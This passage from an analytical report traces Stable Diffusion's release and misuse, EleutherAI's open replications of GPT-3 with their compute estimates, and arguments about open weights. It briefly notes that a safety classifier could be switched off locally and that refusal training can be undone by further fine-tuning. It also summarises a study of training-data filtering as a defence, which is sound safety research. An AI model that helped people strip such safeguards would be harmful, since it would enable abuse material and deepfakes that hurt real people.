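People worried about misuse before the public had the model. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported concern that it lacked the filters DALL-E 2 used to block fake pictures of public figures. The researchers had already warned in their 2021 paper that cheaper image generation would make deepfakes easier to produce and that deepfakes disproportionately harm women. The model card prohibits impersonating people without their consent and showing sexual content to people who have not agreed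 to see it. According to the card, the training data also contained adult material and was unfit for products without further safeguards.

The release included two safeguards: a license that made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a classifier that checked finished pictures and removed unwanted ones. The classifier was on by default, but Stability AI noted that users could readily adjust it, and anyone running the model on a home computer could switch it off. The company's website could also block requests for sexual or violent pictures, which the downloaded version did not do.

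The predicted harms followed. Creative Bloq describes people using the model, and versions they had trained further, to make pornography depicting famous people. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that combats child sexual abuse material online, reported finding nearly 3,000 illegal AI-generated images on one forum.

Stability AI tried to correct some of this in version 2, released in November 2022. Fortune (2022) reports that the company removed sexual pictures from the training data and made it harder to produce pictures of celebrities or imitate particular artists. Many users complained, and they could keep using the first version, which was already on their computers. Because Stability AI had published the weights, it could not change those copies, as a company can when it runs a model only on its own servers.

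In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, the collection from which Stable Diffusion's training data came. Outside organizations confirmed more than 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the collection and published a cleaned version in 2024, but copies of the original and models trained on it remained in circulation.

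### The argument for releasing it

Rombach and colleagues had argued for openness before any of this happened, mainly to widen access to research. If training a leading image model takes hundreds of GPU-days, only a small part of the field can study such models, and everyone else depends on what a few companies choose to disclose. Stability AI (2023) made a more commercial argument to a US House subcommittee, that open release lets workers and firms use and adapt a model for their own purposes.

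Thiel's discovery may be the strongest argument for openness. He could search LAION-5B because it was public. OpenAI had not published the data behind DALL-E 2, so no outsider could check it in the same way. Researchers could also examine Stable Diffusion's internals to study its biases and how much of its training data it had memorized.

Still, this is a better argument for publishing data or giving researchers access than for giving every user a copy of the weights. Stability AI had already shared the model with a thousand researchers before the public release, and studies of bias did not require that release. The release added a great deal of creative and commercial use, along with the misuse. A reasonable person could accept that tradeoff for an image model. Releasing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be just as hard to reverse, and it would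 have no comparable benefit to outweigh one catastrophic misuse.

### What became of the authors

All of the method's authors except Ommer, who stayed at LMU Munich, moved into industry, as AlexNet's had. Rombach, Blattmann, Lorenz and Esser co-wrote Stability AI's March 2024 paper on Stable Diffusion 3. Mostaque resigned that month after quarrels with investors and waves of senior departures, according to Fortune (2024). The four researchers left too, and in August 2024 they and several colleagues launched Black Forest Labs, a German company whose Flux image models soon competed with the best available. It released some of them with open weights and sold access to the strongest.

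### A comparable model for $1,890

In *Stretching Each Dollar* (2025), Sehwag and four colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, describe training a text-to-image model with 1.16 billion parameters for $1,890. Training took 2.6 days on one machine with eight H100s. Their Transformer divided each latent into patches, and for most of the training they hid 75% of the patches, so the network processed only a quarter of them. To limit the damage to quality, they used a small network to mix information between patches before hiding any. The finished model had an FID of 12.7, almost the same as that of the text-to-image model in the 2021 paper.

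The cost fell from Mostaque's $600,000 to $1,890, a factor of about 317, but Sehwag and colleagues claim a factor of only 118. The difference comes mainly from rental prices. Their factor implies that Stable Diffusion cost about $223,000, or $1.50 per A100-hour over 150,000 hours, while Mostaque's figure implies $4. At peak speed, eight H100s running for 2.6 days could do about one ninety-fifth of the computation possible in Stable Diffusion's 150,000 A100-hours. Most of the saving over those three years therefore came from needing less computation.

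That still overstates what a newcomer could do from nothing. The cheap model used an autoencoder that Stability AI had trained and a CLIP-type text encoder. Some of its 37 million training pictures came from Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, a commercial image generator, and the team found that these synthetic pictures helped considerably. The $1,890 also covers only the final run. A graduate student could pay for a system like Stable Diffusion by 2025 largely because the people who built the expensive ones had published so much of their work.

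## EleutherAI: volunteers rebuild GPT-3 in part, 2020–2022

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat service, where volunteers set out to build a free copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a paper that May but had not released the weights. Over the next year and a half, the volunteers trained four language models and published the weights of each. The largest, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion and took 18% as much computing to train.

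EleutherAI was replicating existing work and invented little. Its history is mainly useful for judging how long a company's lead lasts when outsiders know what the company built and roughly how.

### A chat server with free chips

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, which was briefly called LibreAI. In 2019 Leahy had tried to rebuild GPT-2, and kept the result private after safety researchers persuaded him that releasing it would set a bad precedent. He still had access to TPUs through a Google program that lends them to researchers for free. EleutherAI recalled a year after its founding that the founders "didn't actually expect to get very far," but it was the height of the pandemic and they had little else to do. The contributors, most of whom had never met, included a web developer, an undergraduate and a doctoral student.

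The group first needed training text, because OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training data and had given few details of it. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, was of very poor quality, so the group assembled its own collection. *The Pile* (2021), by Gao and eleven others, describes 825 gibibytes of English text from 22 sources, 14 of them new datasets. Filtered web pages supply 18% of the text in one pass through the collection. The rest includes scientific papers, patents, court opinions, program code, film subtitles, emails from the bankrupt company Enron, and books from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Models of GPT-2's size did better in many subjects when trained on the Pile than when trained on Common Crawl alone.

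### GPT-Neo and GPT-J

The first two models, called GPT-Neo, had 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. EleutherAI's *GPT-Neo 2.7B* credits five people and gives 420 billion training tokens for the larger one. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training compute was:

6 × 2.7 × 10⁹ × 420 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is 2.2% of the 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3. The smaller model trained on 380 billion tokens, according to PromptLayer's *GPT-Neo 1.3B*.

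To use Google's chips, the volunteers had to work with Mesh TensorFlow, a software library they found badly documented and miserable to debug. They thought of both models as practice for something much larger and left the finished files on their hard drives for months. They released the models on March 21, 2021, and the level of interest surprised them.

Ben Wang then wrote a simpler training program. He and Aran Komatsuzaki used it to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model they released in June 2021. On the same hardware, the new program processed slightly more text per second than the one used for the largest GPT-Neo model, although GPT-J has more than twice as many parameters. InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021) reports a 125% gain in training efficiency.

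EleutherAI's page for the model lists 402 billion tokens, which works out to 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. An estimate based on the hardware is similar. Training took about five weeks, or 3 million seconds, on 128 third-generation TPU chips. The developers measured a useful speed of 5.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second across all the chips, which makes 1.6 × 10²² FLOP.

### GPT-NeoX-20B

The day after the Pile came out, EleutherAI announced a deal with CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs. CoreWeave would lend the group enough GPUs to train a model the size of GPT-3. In return, the volunteers would thank the company prominently, publish the weights, and try to distill the model into a smaller one that was cheaper to run. Neither side would pay the other. Microsoft had exclusive rights to GPT-3's underlying model, and CoreWeave wanted to break that monopoly for business reasons.

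By mid-2021 the group had a program that could train a model with 175 billion parameters, but a global chip shortage was holding up the hardware. Twelve servers with eight A100 GPUs each eventually arrived, and the volunteers needed another two weeks to get the network between them working well.

A model with 20 billion parameters takes up 40 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which would fill a 40-gigabyte A100 chip and leave no room for the calculations. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) describe spreading each copy of the model over the eight chips of one server. They cut the 44 layers into four groups and divided the weights in each group between two chips. The twelve servers each worked on different text and pooled their adjustments after every step, so each step covered 3.15 million tokens.

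The volunteers lacked the resources for trial runs at full size to find good settings, so they chose a learning rate between the values OpenAI had published for two versions of GPT-3. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment to the model during training. But they also changed parts of the design, and they suspected that the borrowed settings were "no longer optimal, and potentially never were."

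GPT-3 marks word order by adding a set of learned numbers to each word, whereas GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B use rotary embeddings, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. This method treats pairs of numbers in each query and key as points on a plane and turns each point around the center by an angle proportional to the word's position. Position then affects the attention score only through the distance between the two words. For example, if a query and a key both start at (1, 0) and the turn is 30 degrees per word, two words that are two places apart score cos 60°, or 0.5, whether they are the third and fifth words or the 103rd and 105th.

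The group wanted to keep saved copies of the model from throughout the training run but had not set aside enough storage, so somebody had to move files by hand before the disk filled up. EleutherAI admits in its second retrospective that they forgot more than once and the run crashed. They also found a coding mistake in the network's layers when it was too late to start again, though small tests suggested the mistake did no harm.

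Sources disagree about how much text the model trained on. The retrospective gives 400 billion tokens, but Black and colleagues report 150,000 steps of 3.15 million tokens, or 472 billion. The hardware figures fit the higher number better. The 96 chips ran for 1,830 hours at 117 trillion FLOP per second each:

96 × 1.17 × 10¹⁴ × 1,830 × 3,600 ≈ 7.4 × 10²² FLOP

To save memory, the program repeated the forward pass during the backward pass, which raises the work from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. If the reported speed includes the repeated work, as it probably does, the chips processed about 460 billion tokens. By the standard rule, which excludes the repeated work, 472 billion tokens come to 5.7 × 10²² FLOP.

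| Model | Released | Core team | Chips | Tokens | FLOP | Share of GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | March 2021 | 5 | TPUs, number not given | 380 billion | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 1.0% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | March 2021 | 5 | TPUs, number not given | 420 billion | 6.8 × 10²¹ | 2.2% |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 2 | 128 TPUs, 5 weeks | 402 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | 4.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 5 | 96 A100s, 76 days | 472 billion | 5.7 × 10²² | 18% |

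The GPT-NeoX-20B paper lists seventeen authors, but only five of them built the training setup. EleutherAI's four models together took about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute.

The last model used about 176,000 A100-hours, somewhat more than Stable Diffusion did later that year. At the same $4 per hour, that would be worth about $700,000. Scaling experiments, testing and evaluation took the equivalent of running the same machines for another 920 hours, so the final run accounted for two-thirds of the project's computing. Epoch AI estimated the comparable share at OpenAI in 2024 at about 10%. The comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that a team copying a known design can skip most of the experiments needed to find one.

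### How good the copies were

In the tests below, a model must supply the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), work out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande), or choose the more sensible way to do a practical task (PIQA). Guessing would score 50% on the last two. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, which allows a fairly close comparison.

| Model | FLOP | LAMBADA | Winogrande | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
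| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 57.2% | 55.0% | 71.1% |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 63.6% | 58.7% | 75.1% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 6.8 × 10²¹ | 62.2% | 56.5% | 73.0% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 67.1% | 62.3% | 75.6% |
| GPT-J 6B | 1.5 × 10²² | 69.7% | 65.3% | 76.5% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 1.2 × 10²² | 70.3% | 64.5% | 78.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 5.7 × 10²² | 72.0% | 66.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3 13B | 2.3 × 10²² | 72.5% | 67.9% | 78.5% |
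| GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 76.2% | 70.2% | 81.0% |

The GPT-Neo models were clearly worse than OpenAI's models of the same size, despite using more training compute. GPT-J roughly matched OpenAI's model of similar size. GPT-NeoX-20B did about as well as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was trained with less than half the compute. The GPT-3 scores are OpenAI's own and are slightly high. When the volunteers tested the largest GPT-3 themselves through OpenAI's paid service, it scored 0.3 to 1.9 points lower on these three tests.

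Results on other tests were mixed. GPT-NeoX-20B correctly answered 68% of two-digit subtraction problems, compared with 58% for the full GPT-3, but only 10% of three-digit addition problems, compared with GPT-3's 34%. On trivia questions, it scored 26% and GPT-3 scored 41%. Black and colleagues suspect that the many equations in the Pile helped with arithmetic, but they warn that this may not mean better reasoning.

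Small choices in testing could affect scores more than real differences between models. On one standard multiple-choice exam, the usual method checks which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability. Checking the text of the answers instead raised scores about as much as going from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. A bug in the program that merged the pieces of GPT-NeoX-20B also made some of the scores the group published for it too low, and people were still asking about the model's disappointing performance long after the correction.

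### Why the group stopped at 20 billion

GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely available language model when it came out in February 2022. Biderman, one of its lead authors, later wrote in a statement to the US Senate that three of the group's models had successively been the largest. That ranking leaves out a few candidates, such as Megatron-11B, whose published code the volunteers could not get to work.

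EleutherAI had aimed for a model with 175 billion parameters, but the borrowed cluster was too small for that. At the rate it trained GPT-NeoX-20B, the cluster would have needed almost 14 months to match the computation used to train GPT-3. More donated chips could have solved this, and in the original deal CoreWeave had promised enough for a model of GPT-3's size.

The group was also running out of people. Members had day jobs, and a lot of the work was dull. According to the retrospective, people won't do boring things they don't want to do unless somebody pays them. Gao and Wang joined OpenAI. Leahy and Black left to start Conjecture, an AI safety company, and Stability AI hired most of the people with image-generation experience. Biderman concluded that unpaid volunteers were very hard to keep once their work at EleutherAI had qualified them for six-figure salaries elsewhere. For a few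 months in 2022, the remaining members sometimes wondered whether the group was over.

Two much better-funded projects reached the goal that year. Meta trained OPT-175B and in May began giving the weights to researchers who applied for them. In July, BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers with time on a French public supercomputer, released BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that anyone could download. Several EleutherAI members had worked with BigScience. By the end of the year, GPT-NeoX-20B was in a three-way tie for sixth among open models.

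The public had a model equal to the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 about a year after OpenAI's paper, and could download one of GPT-3's full size after 26 months. Companies that kept their models private could move faster. The Israeli company AI21 Labs announced Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, after 15 months. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI had expected a lead of about six months at best. Open models took longer than that to match GPT-3's size, and a model of equal size is not necessarily as capable. By early 2022, OpenAI was also offering versions of GPT-3 that were much better at following instructions.

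### Six days from release to workaround

The group's image tools needed far less hardware, because their developers could combine networks that others had already trained. The central figure was Katherine Crowson, an artist and programmer known online as RiversHaveWings. In spring 2021 EleutherAI members developed VQGAN-CLIP, which makes pictures from written descriptions without any new training. It combines OpenAI's CLIP with VQGAN, an image generator from the German researchers who later developed latent diffusion.

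The program starts with a random picture in VQGAN's compressed form and has CLIP score how well it fits the description. It then works back through both networks to find how to change the compressed picture to raise the score. It repeats this several hundred times, while the networks' parameters stay fixed. A volunteer connected the program to the chat server, where one picture of a rainy scene took 500 rounds and eight and a half minutes. By July 2021 the service had made more than 35,000 pictures. Users found that adding "unreal engine," the name of software for making video games, to a description made the results look much better, apparently because CLIP had learned to associate those words with polished images.

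On July 19, 2021, OpenAI released diffusion models trained on ImageNet. EleutherAI says that OpenAI justified the release in its documentation by saying the models could not generate anything outside ImageNet's categories. Six days later Crowson had a way around this limit, CLIP-guided diffusion. At each step, as the diffusion model removes noise, CLIP scores the unfinished picture against a description, and the program adjusts the picture to improve the score. Over many steps, these adjustments can produce pictures of things that no single ImageNet category covers.

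The pictures were clearly worse than those from OpenAI's first DALL-E, but anyone could make them in a free online notebook. Though the episode is small and its result harmless, it is the best evidence in this case that a few outsiders can move quickly, since rebuilding part of GPT-3 took many months and a large loan of chips. OpenAI may well have been right about what the diffusion models could do alone, but the new ability came from combining them with CLIP, which OpenAI had also released, six months earlier.

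### The argument for release

EleutherAI presented its language models as a contribution to safety, which surprised people who thought caution meant keeping models private. Its *Why Release a Large Language Model* (2021) makes the case in three parts.

The first is that researchers need a model's weights to study how it works inside, and some abilities appear only in large models. Because GPT-3 had existed for a year without catastrophe, the group was confident that models of that size were not "world-endingly dangerous." Researchers therefore had a chance to study them before later models became that dangerous.

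EleutherAI also argued that OpenAI had already done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed that scaling up a simple design was enough. The group expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to do more than 99% of the harm, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them. It saw propaganda and spam as problems that society has to face anyway, and compared language models to Photoshop, which nobody had tried to ban.

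Black and colleagues added in 2022 that companies and governments were far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with a language model. They accepted that a release could speed up AI development and leave less time to make it safe, but thought their release would have little effect because the companies working hardest to advance AI already had better models.

Some outsiders were uneasy, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who found it "quite mysterious" that Google was supplying computing for these replications without openly acknowledging it. Clark (2021) credited EleutherAI in *Import AI 253* with at least publishing its reasons, though he might not agree with all of them.

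The research argument has held up best. In 2022, Black and colleagues listed seven papers that earlier public models had made possible, on subjects such as how much training text a model memorizes and where it stores facts. The group also offered copies of GPT-NeoX-20B saved throughout its training to anyone who asked, but a year later it had received no serious requests. Pythia, a set of smaller models from December 2022 designed for the same kind of study, drew citations from two papers within a week.

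The claim about futility is weaker. The 2021 essay argues that if "random volunteers on the internet" with donated computing can build such a model, just about anyone can. But the volunteers hadn't built one, and never did. The models they did build required hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of lent hardware and people skilled enough for OpenAI to hire. Their record supports the view that a rich company or a government could copy GPT-3, but not that a small group with bad intentions and no donor could. A release makes the most difference to such a group, because running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one. GPT-J needed a little more than 12 gigabytes of memory to run, and GPT-NeoX-20B could run on two gaming cards.

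EleutherAI may also have affected competition more than it expected, mostly through its data. AI21 Labs confirmed to the volunteers that it had trained Jurassic-1 on the Pile. Months of their unpaid work had therefore benefited a commercial developer, rather than researchers who had no other access to large models.

A more basic problem is that the reasoning assumes the best existing models are safe. A group that always releases models a year or two behind the leaders will eventually release a dangerous one, if the leaders ever build one. EleutherAI did say it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, on the grounds that nobody could know what such a model might do. But the essay gives no rule for the sizes in between. To their credit, Black and colleagues wrote that their case "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release,"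 and their case was probably right for models as limited as these four.

### From chat server to nonprofit

In early 2023 EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute, mainly so it could pay people. It wrote that most contributors could not sustain doing leading research on top of a forty-hour week. Other organizations were by then releasing large models, so the group turned to studying them. In late 2026 EleutherAI had 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers, and still did most of its work in public on Discord. Its newer training dataset, the Common Pile, contains only openly licensed text.

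EleutherAI now also works on a safety problem that its own releases raised. Developers usually make a model safer after the main training by teaching it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with a little more training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether it is safer to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. They filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

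The filtered models did as well as ordinary ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, over up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Existing safeguards applied after training had given less than a tenth as much resistance. Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors, said in the University of Oxford's announcement that the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities." That is too strong, because the models could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool. An attacker with more text and computing power might also get further than the team did.

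The study is still a marked change from 2021, when the group called it futile to try to keep such technology from bad actors. A developer that filters its training data can publish a model's weights while withholding some of the knowledge. Nobody yet knows how well this works in much larger models, which may be able to infer what the filter removed. EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, another safety group, wanted to test this but lacked the computing power, and hoped to start in 2026. EleutherAI also runs an accelerator program with FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, to support work on making open-weight models safer during their main training.

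## What the five cases have in common and where they differ

The two tables below split the five cases into seven rows. The Transformer and the first GPT have separate rows because they came from different companies, and Stable Diffusion has its own row because it cost much more to train than the university models behind it. The hardware and compute figures are for one final training run. The EleutherAI row covers only the largest of its four language models.

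| Case | People | Chips and time | Training compute (FLOP) | Kind of landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 3 | 2 gaming cards, 5–6 days | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | Demonstration |
| GANs, 2014 | 8 | Not published; first test took 2 minutes | Unknown | New method |
| Transformer, 2017 | 8 | 8 P100s, 3.5 days | 1–2.3 × 10¹⁹ | New method |
| First GPT, 2018 | 4 | 8 P6000s, about 30 days | 8 × 10¹⁹ | Demonstration |
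| Latent diffusion, 2021 | 5 | Equivalent of 1 A100 for 123 days | 1 × 10²¹ | New method |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | 2 | 256 A100s, about 24 days | 5 × 10²² | Public release |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, 2022 | 5 | 96 A100s, 76 days | 5.7 × 10²² | Partial replication and public release |

| Case | Taken from others | Who paid | Where the people went |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet, CUDA, LeCun's network design | No sponsor named; costs were small | Google, which bought their company |
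| GANs | Theano, standard image sets | Canadian research funders; a Google fellowship for Goodfellow | Goodfellow to Google; Bengio stayed in Montreal |
| Transformer | Attention, public translation data | Google | All eight later left, most to found companies |
| First GPT | The Transformer, pretraining with fine-tuning, a collection of books | OpenAI | Radford and Sutskever stayed for GPT-2 |
| Latent diffusion | Diffusion models, LAION's pictures | German public funders | Four of the five to Stability AI, then their own company |
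| Stable Diffusion | Latent diffusion, CLIP, LAION's pictures | Stability AI | As above |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3's published design, lent chips | CoreWeave | OpenAI, Stability AI, Conjecture; some stayed |

### What the teams shared

All the teams used things that larger groups had made. In an epilogue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient" in the success of neural networks. GANs fit this pattern least, since Goodfellow's data were small standard sets and much of his software came from his own laboratory. Stable Diffusion fits it best, because it contains part of a network that OpenAI had paid to train. But almost everyone in machine learning reuses data and software, so this does little to explain why these teams succeeded and others did not.

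The teams also had long experience with related work. Krizhevsky had already written a program for training convolutional networks, Goodfellow's laboratory had worked on generative models for years, and the latent diffusion group had built VQGAN. EleutherAI is a partial exception, because its volunteers had mixed backgrounds and were following a published design, which takes less judgment than finding a new one.

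Some people appear in more than one case. Sutskever worked on AlexNet and the first GPT, and Radford led the first GPT and then CLIP, which Stable Diffusion uses. EleutherAI set out to copy a successor to the first GPT, and some of its members later joined Stability AI. Because the five cases are connected, they are weaker evidence about small teams in general than five independent cases would be.

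Quick tests that needed little compute helped most of the teams that developed methods. Goodfellow's test produced digits in two minutes, the standard Transformer took 12 hours to train, and the latent diffusion group compared its compression settings on a single A100. Krizhevsky needed almost a week per full run, but he could repeat it dozens of times in a year. GPT needed a month of pretraining, although Howard and Ruder had already tested much of the recipe on a smaller scale. EleutherAI could not do full-size trial runs of its largest model.

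A quick test that needs little compute also lets people try ideas that their colleagues consider bad. Goodfellow told Bauman that a little alcohol had helped, because researchers in the lab may dismiss an idea "just a little bit too early." His friends had a sound objection, but he settled the matter in an hour. If the test had taken a month on a shared cluster, he would have had to persuade somebody first.

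Many of these people went to work for companies. By 2017 Krizhevsky and Hinton were at Google and Sutskever was at OpenAI. The Transformer team left a large company for new ones, while Ommer and Bengio stayed at their universities. Still, none of the five teams remained an independent group working on its own cheap hardware. EleutherAI came closest, but it had to become an institute with paid staff.

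### Methods were cheap and competitive systems were not

The clearest difference in the first table is that the two teams that gave the public a system used far more computing than the teams that introduced or demonstrated a method. Multiplying chips by days gives about 11 chip-days for AlexNet, 28 for the Transformer, 123 for latent diffusion and 240 for the first GPT. Stable Diffusion took 6,250 and GPT-NeoX-20B about 7,300, on chips far faster than those of 2012 or 2018, and both teams needed someone else's cluster.

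The public systems also came last, so the difference could reflect growth in computing use across the field. Latent diffusion helps to separate the two explanations. Stable Diffusion took about 50 times the chip time of the ImageNet model that the same researchers had published eight months earlier, which is too large an increase for eight months of general growth to explain.

A better explanation is that people judged the two kinds of work by different standards. Goodfellow could use blurry digits to show that his method had promise, but Stable Diffusion had to produce pictures that people would want even though DALL-E 2 already existed, and EleutherAI was trying to match GPT-3. By contrast, OpenAI trained the first GPT on one machine and published its weights when the public had no much larger model to compare it with.

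CLIP-guided diffusion, Katherine Crowson's image tool, is an exception. According to EleutherAI, it and similar tools saved tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours compared with training a model like the first DALL-E, though their pictures were clearly worse. A small team can sometimes skip the expensive training, but only if someone else, here OpenAI, has already done it and published the result.

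### The missing failures

All of these patterns come from successful teams, and nobody knows how many similar teams failed. The successes alone therefore can't show whether a trait they all shared made success more likely. Suppose, in an invented example, that 1,000 small teams attempt something ambitious and five succeed, all of them with years of practice. If 95% of the failed teams had just as much practice, about 0.5% of practiced teams succeeded, the same rate as for teams in general. If only 10% of the failed teams had it, nearly 5% of practiced teams succeeded.

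The tables leave out good work that did not become a landmark, which even Goodfellow's excellent laboratory produced. In 2013 he published Maxout, a type of network unit, in what became the most cited paper of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. He told his girlfriend that GANs would be bigger than Maxout, and says that people who hear the story now ask what Maxout is. While he worked on GANs, his adviser, Bengio, was developing a rival, the generative stochastic network. Goodfellow and colleagues used it as one of their comparisons, and GANs soon overshadowed it. The laboratory's entirely unsuccessful ideas probably never reached print.

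Luck is another reason for caution. Goodfellow's first settings happened to work. EleutherAI had planned to train GPT-NeoX-20B on one pass through the Pile, but kept going because the model was still improving. A few months later DeepMind published research on how much text a model of a given size should be trained on, and the volunteers found they had used about the right amount "completely by happenstance." An equally skilled team could easily have stopped earlier.

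One reply is that a low success rate is little comfort when a single success could do great harm. If each of n attempts has an independent chance p of succeeding, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 5,000 give more than 99%. For someone worried about a catastrophe, this combined chance matters more than any one team's odds. AlexNet is a counterexample to the claim that a few people with ordinary machines could never change the field.

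I think this reply is correct if attempts fail independently, as the formula assumes, but they often fail for the same reason. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that many researchers in the 1980s wrongly concluded that deep networks were too difficult to train from random starting weights. They think the networks lacked labeled data and computing power. Another thousand attempts in 1990 would probably have failed too, but once both were available, several groups could succeed within a short time. A long run of failures may therefore be a poor guide to the next attempt's chances if something important has just become easier to get.

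Close rivals complicate the inference in a different way. The Swiss group had trained similar networks on gaming cards before AlexNet, Howard and Ruder had most of the method behind GPT, and AI21 Labs built a model of GPT-3's size while EleutherAI was still waiting for chips. In such cases the famous team may have brought the result forward by only a year or two. That makes the team less remarkable, but it is no reason to worry less about the danger, because stopping one group would not have stopped the others. The Transformer is the main case with no obvious close rival.

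### Large projects of the same years

The tables also leave out landmarks from large projects. Four systems from 2012 to 2021, including a cheap copy of an expensive original, help correct this.

| Project | Authors | Hardware for training | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's image network, 2012 | 8 | 1,000 machines, 16,000 processor cores | 3 days |
| Stanford's rebuilding, 2013 | 6 | 3 machines, 12 gaming cards | About 2 days |
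| AlphaGo, 2015 | 20 | 50 GPUs | About 29 days in all |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 34 | 64 TPU chips | About 11 days for one version |

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tried to teach Google's network what objects look like without using labels. They trained it to compress and reconstruct frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The network had a billion parameters, about 17 times as many as AlexNet. After training, the single unit that best separated faces from other pictures was right 81.7% of the time. Always answering "not a face" would have scored 64.8%, and the best simple filter scored 74%. When they trained without the pictures in which a standard program had found faces, the best unit's score fell to 72.5%.

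The eight-author team behind Google's network was small, but its thousand machines were among the largest hardware setups in the field. With further training, the network correctly identified 15.8% of ImageNet pictures among 22,000 categories, a relative improvement of 70% on the previous best. But later that year, three people with two gaming cards had far more influence on computer vision. They used a more effective approach, training directly on labels and reusing each filter across the whole image, which Google's network did not do.

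The hardware advantage did not last long. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues trained a similar network with 1.8 billion parameters on three machines, each with four gaming graphics cards. Its best unit for faces scored 88.2% on a comparable test. Two days of training at about a trillion operations per second per card comes to at most 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly four times AlexNet's total.

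The main obstacle was communication between machines. A GPU could calculate the adjustments to 250 million parameters in milliseconds per image, but sending them to another machine over an ordinary network took at least eight seconds. Coates and colleagues bought much faster network equipment and gave each GPU its own region of the image, so that the GPUs mostly had to exchange values near the borders between regions. They also grouped units that looked at the same patch, which turned an awkward calculation into matrix multiplication, which GPUs do well.

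The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) presented this as good news for "cash-strapped companies and institutions." It was, but the team already had ties to Google and Nvidia. Andrew Ng was an author of both papers and had been a visiting scholar at Google, one of the six authors worked at Nvidia, and the team thanked Quoc Le, the first author of the Google paper, for helping them reproduce it. The project is good evidence that expensive computing can become cheap within a year or so, but weaker evidence that people without such ties could have done the same work alone.

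The Stanford team then trained a network with 11.2 billion parameters on 16 machines. It did worse than their smaller network, scoring 86.5% on faces and 69.4% on cats. The smaller network had scored 73.0% on cats. The team had made networks of this size affordable, but nobody yet knew how to use them for this kind of learning, and Coates and colleagues concluded that they might need new algorithms.

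AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, was a larger effort. It plays the board game Go by searching through possible continuations, using one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who will win. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) credits twelve people with designing and training the networks and eight with the search, with some overlap. Training on 50 GPUs took about three weeks to imitate human players, another day to improve through self-play, and a week to learn to judge positions. That is about 1,450 chip-days, six times the first GPT's total and less than a quarter of Stable Diffusion's.

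The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui also ran on 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs during its games. The extra hardware mattered more against a professional than against other programs, which AlphaGo could beat on one machine with 48 processors and a single GPU. On that machine it had a rating of 2,181, compared with 1,929 for the best commercial program, Crazy Stone, which implies winning about 80% of games.

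Small groups worked out the first step towards AlphaGo, predicting experts' moves, and a larger team turned it into a system that could beat a professional. Four of AlphaGo's authors had already published a network that predicted moves, and two outside researchers, Clark and Storkey, had built another. Clark and Storkey's network predicted 44.4% of moves correctly, while AlphaGo's reached 57.0%, and Silver and colleagues found that small gains in accuracy made a large difference to playing strength. The larger team also benefited from Google's earlier spending, since it trained its networks with DistBelief, the software behind the 2012 image network, which Dean, Corrado and colleagues (2012) describe in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*.

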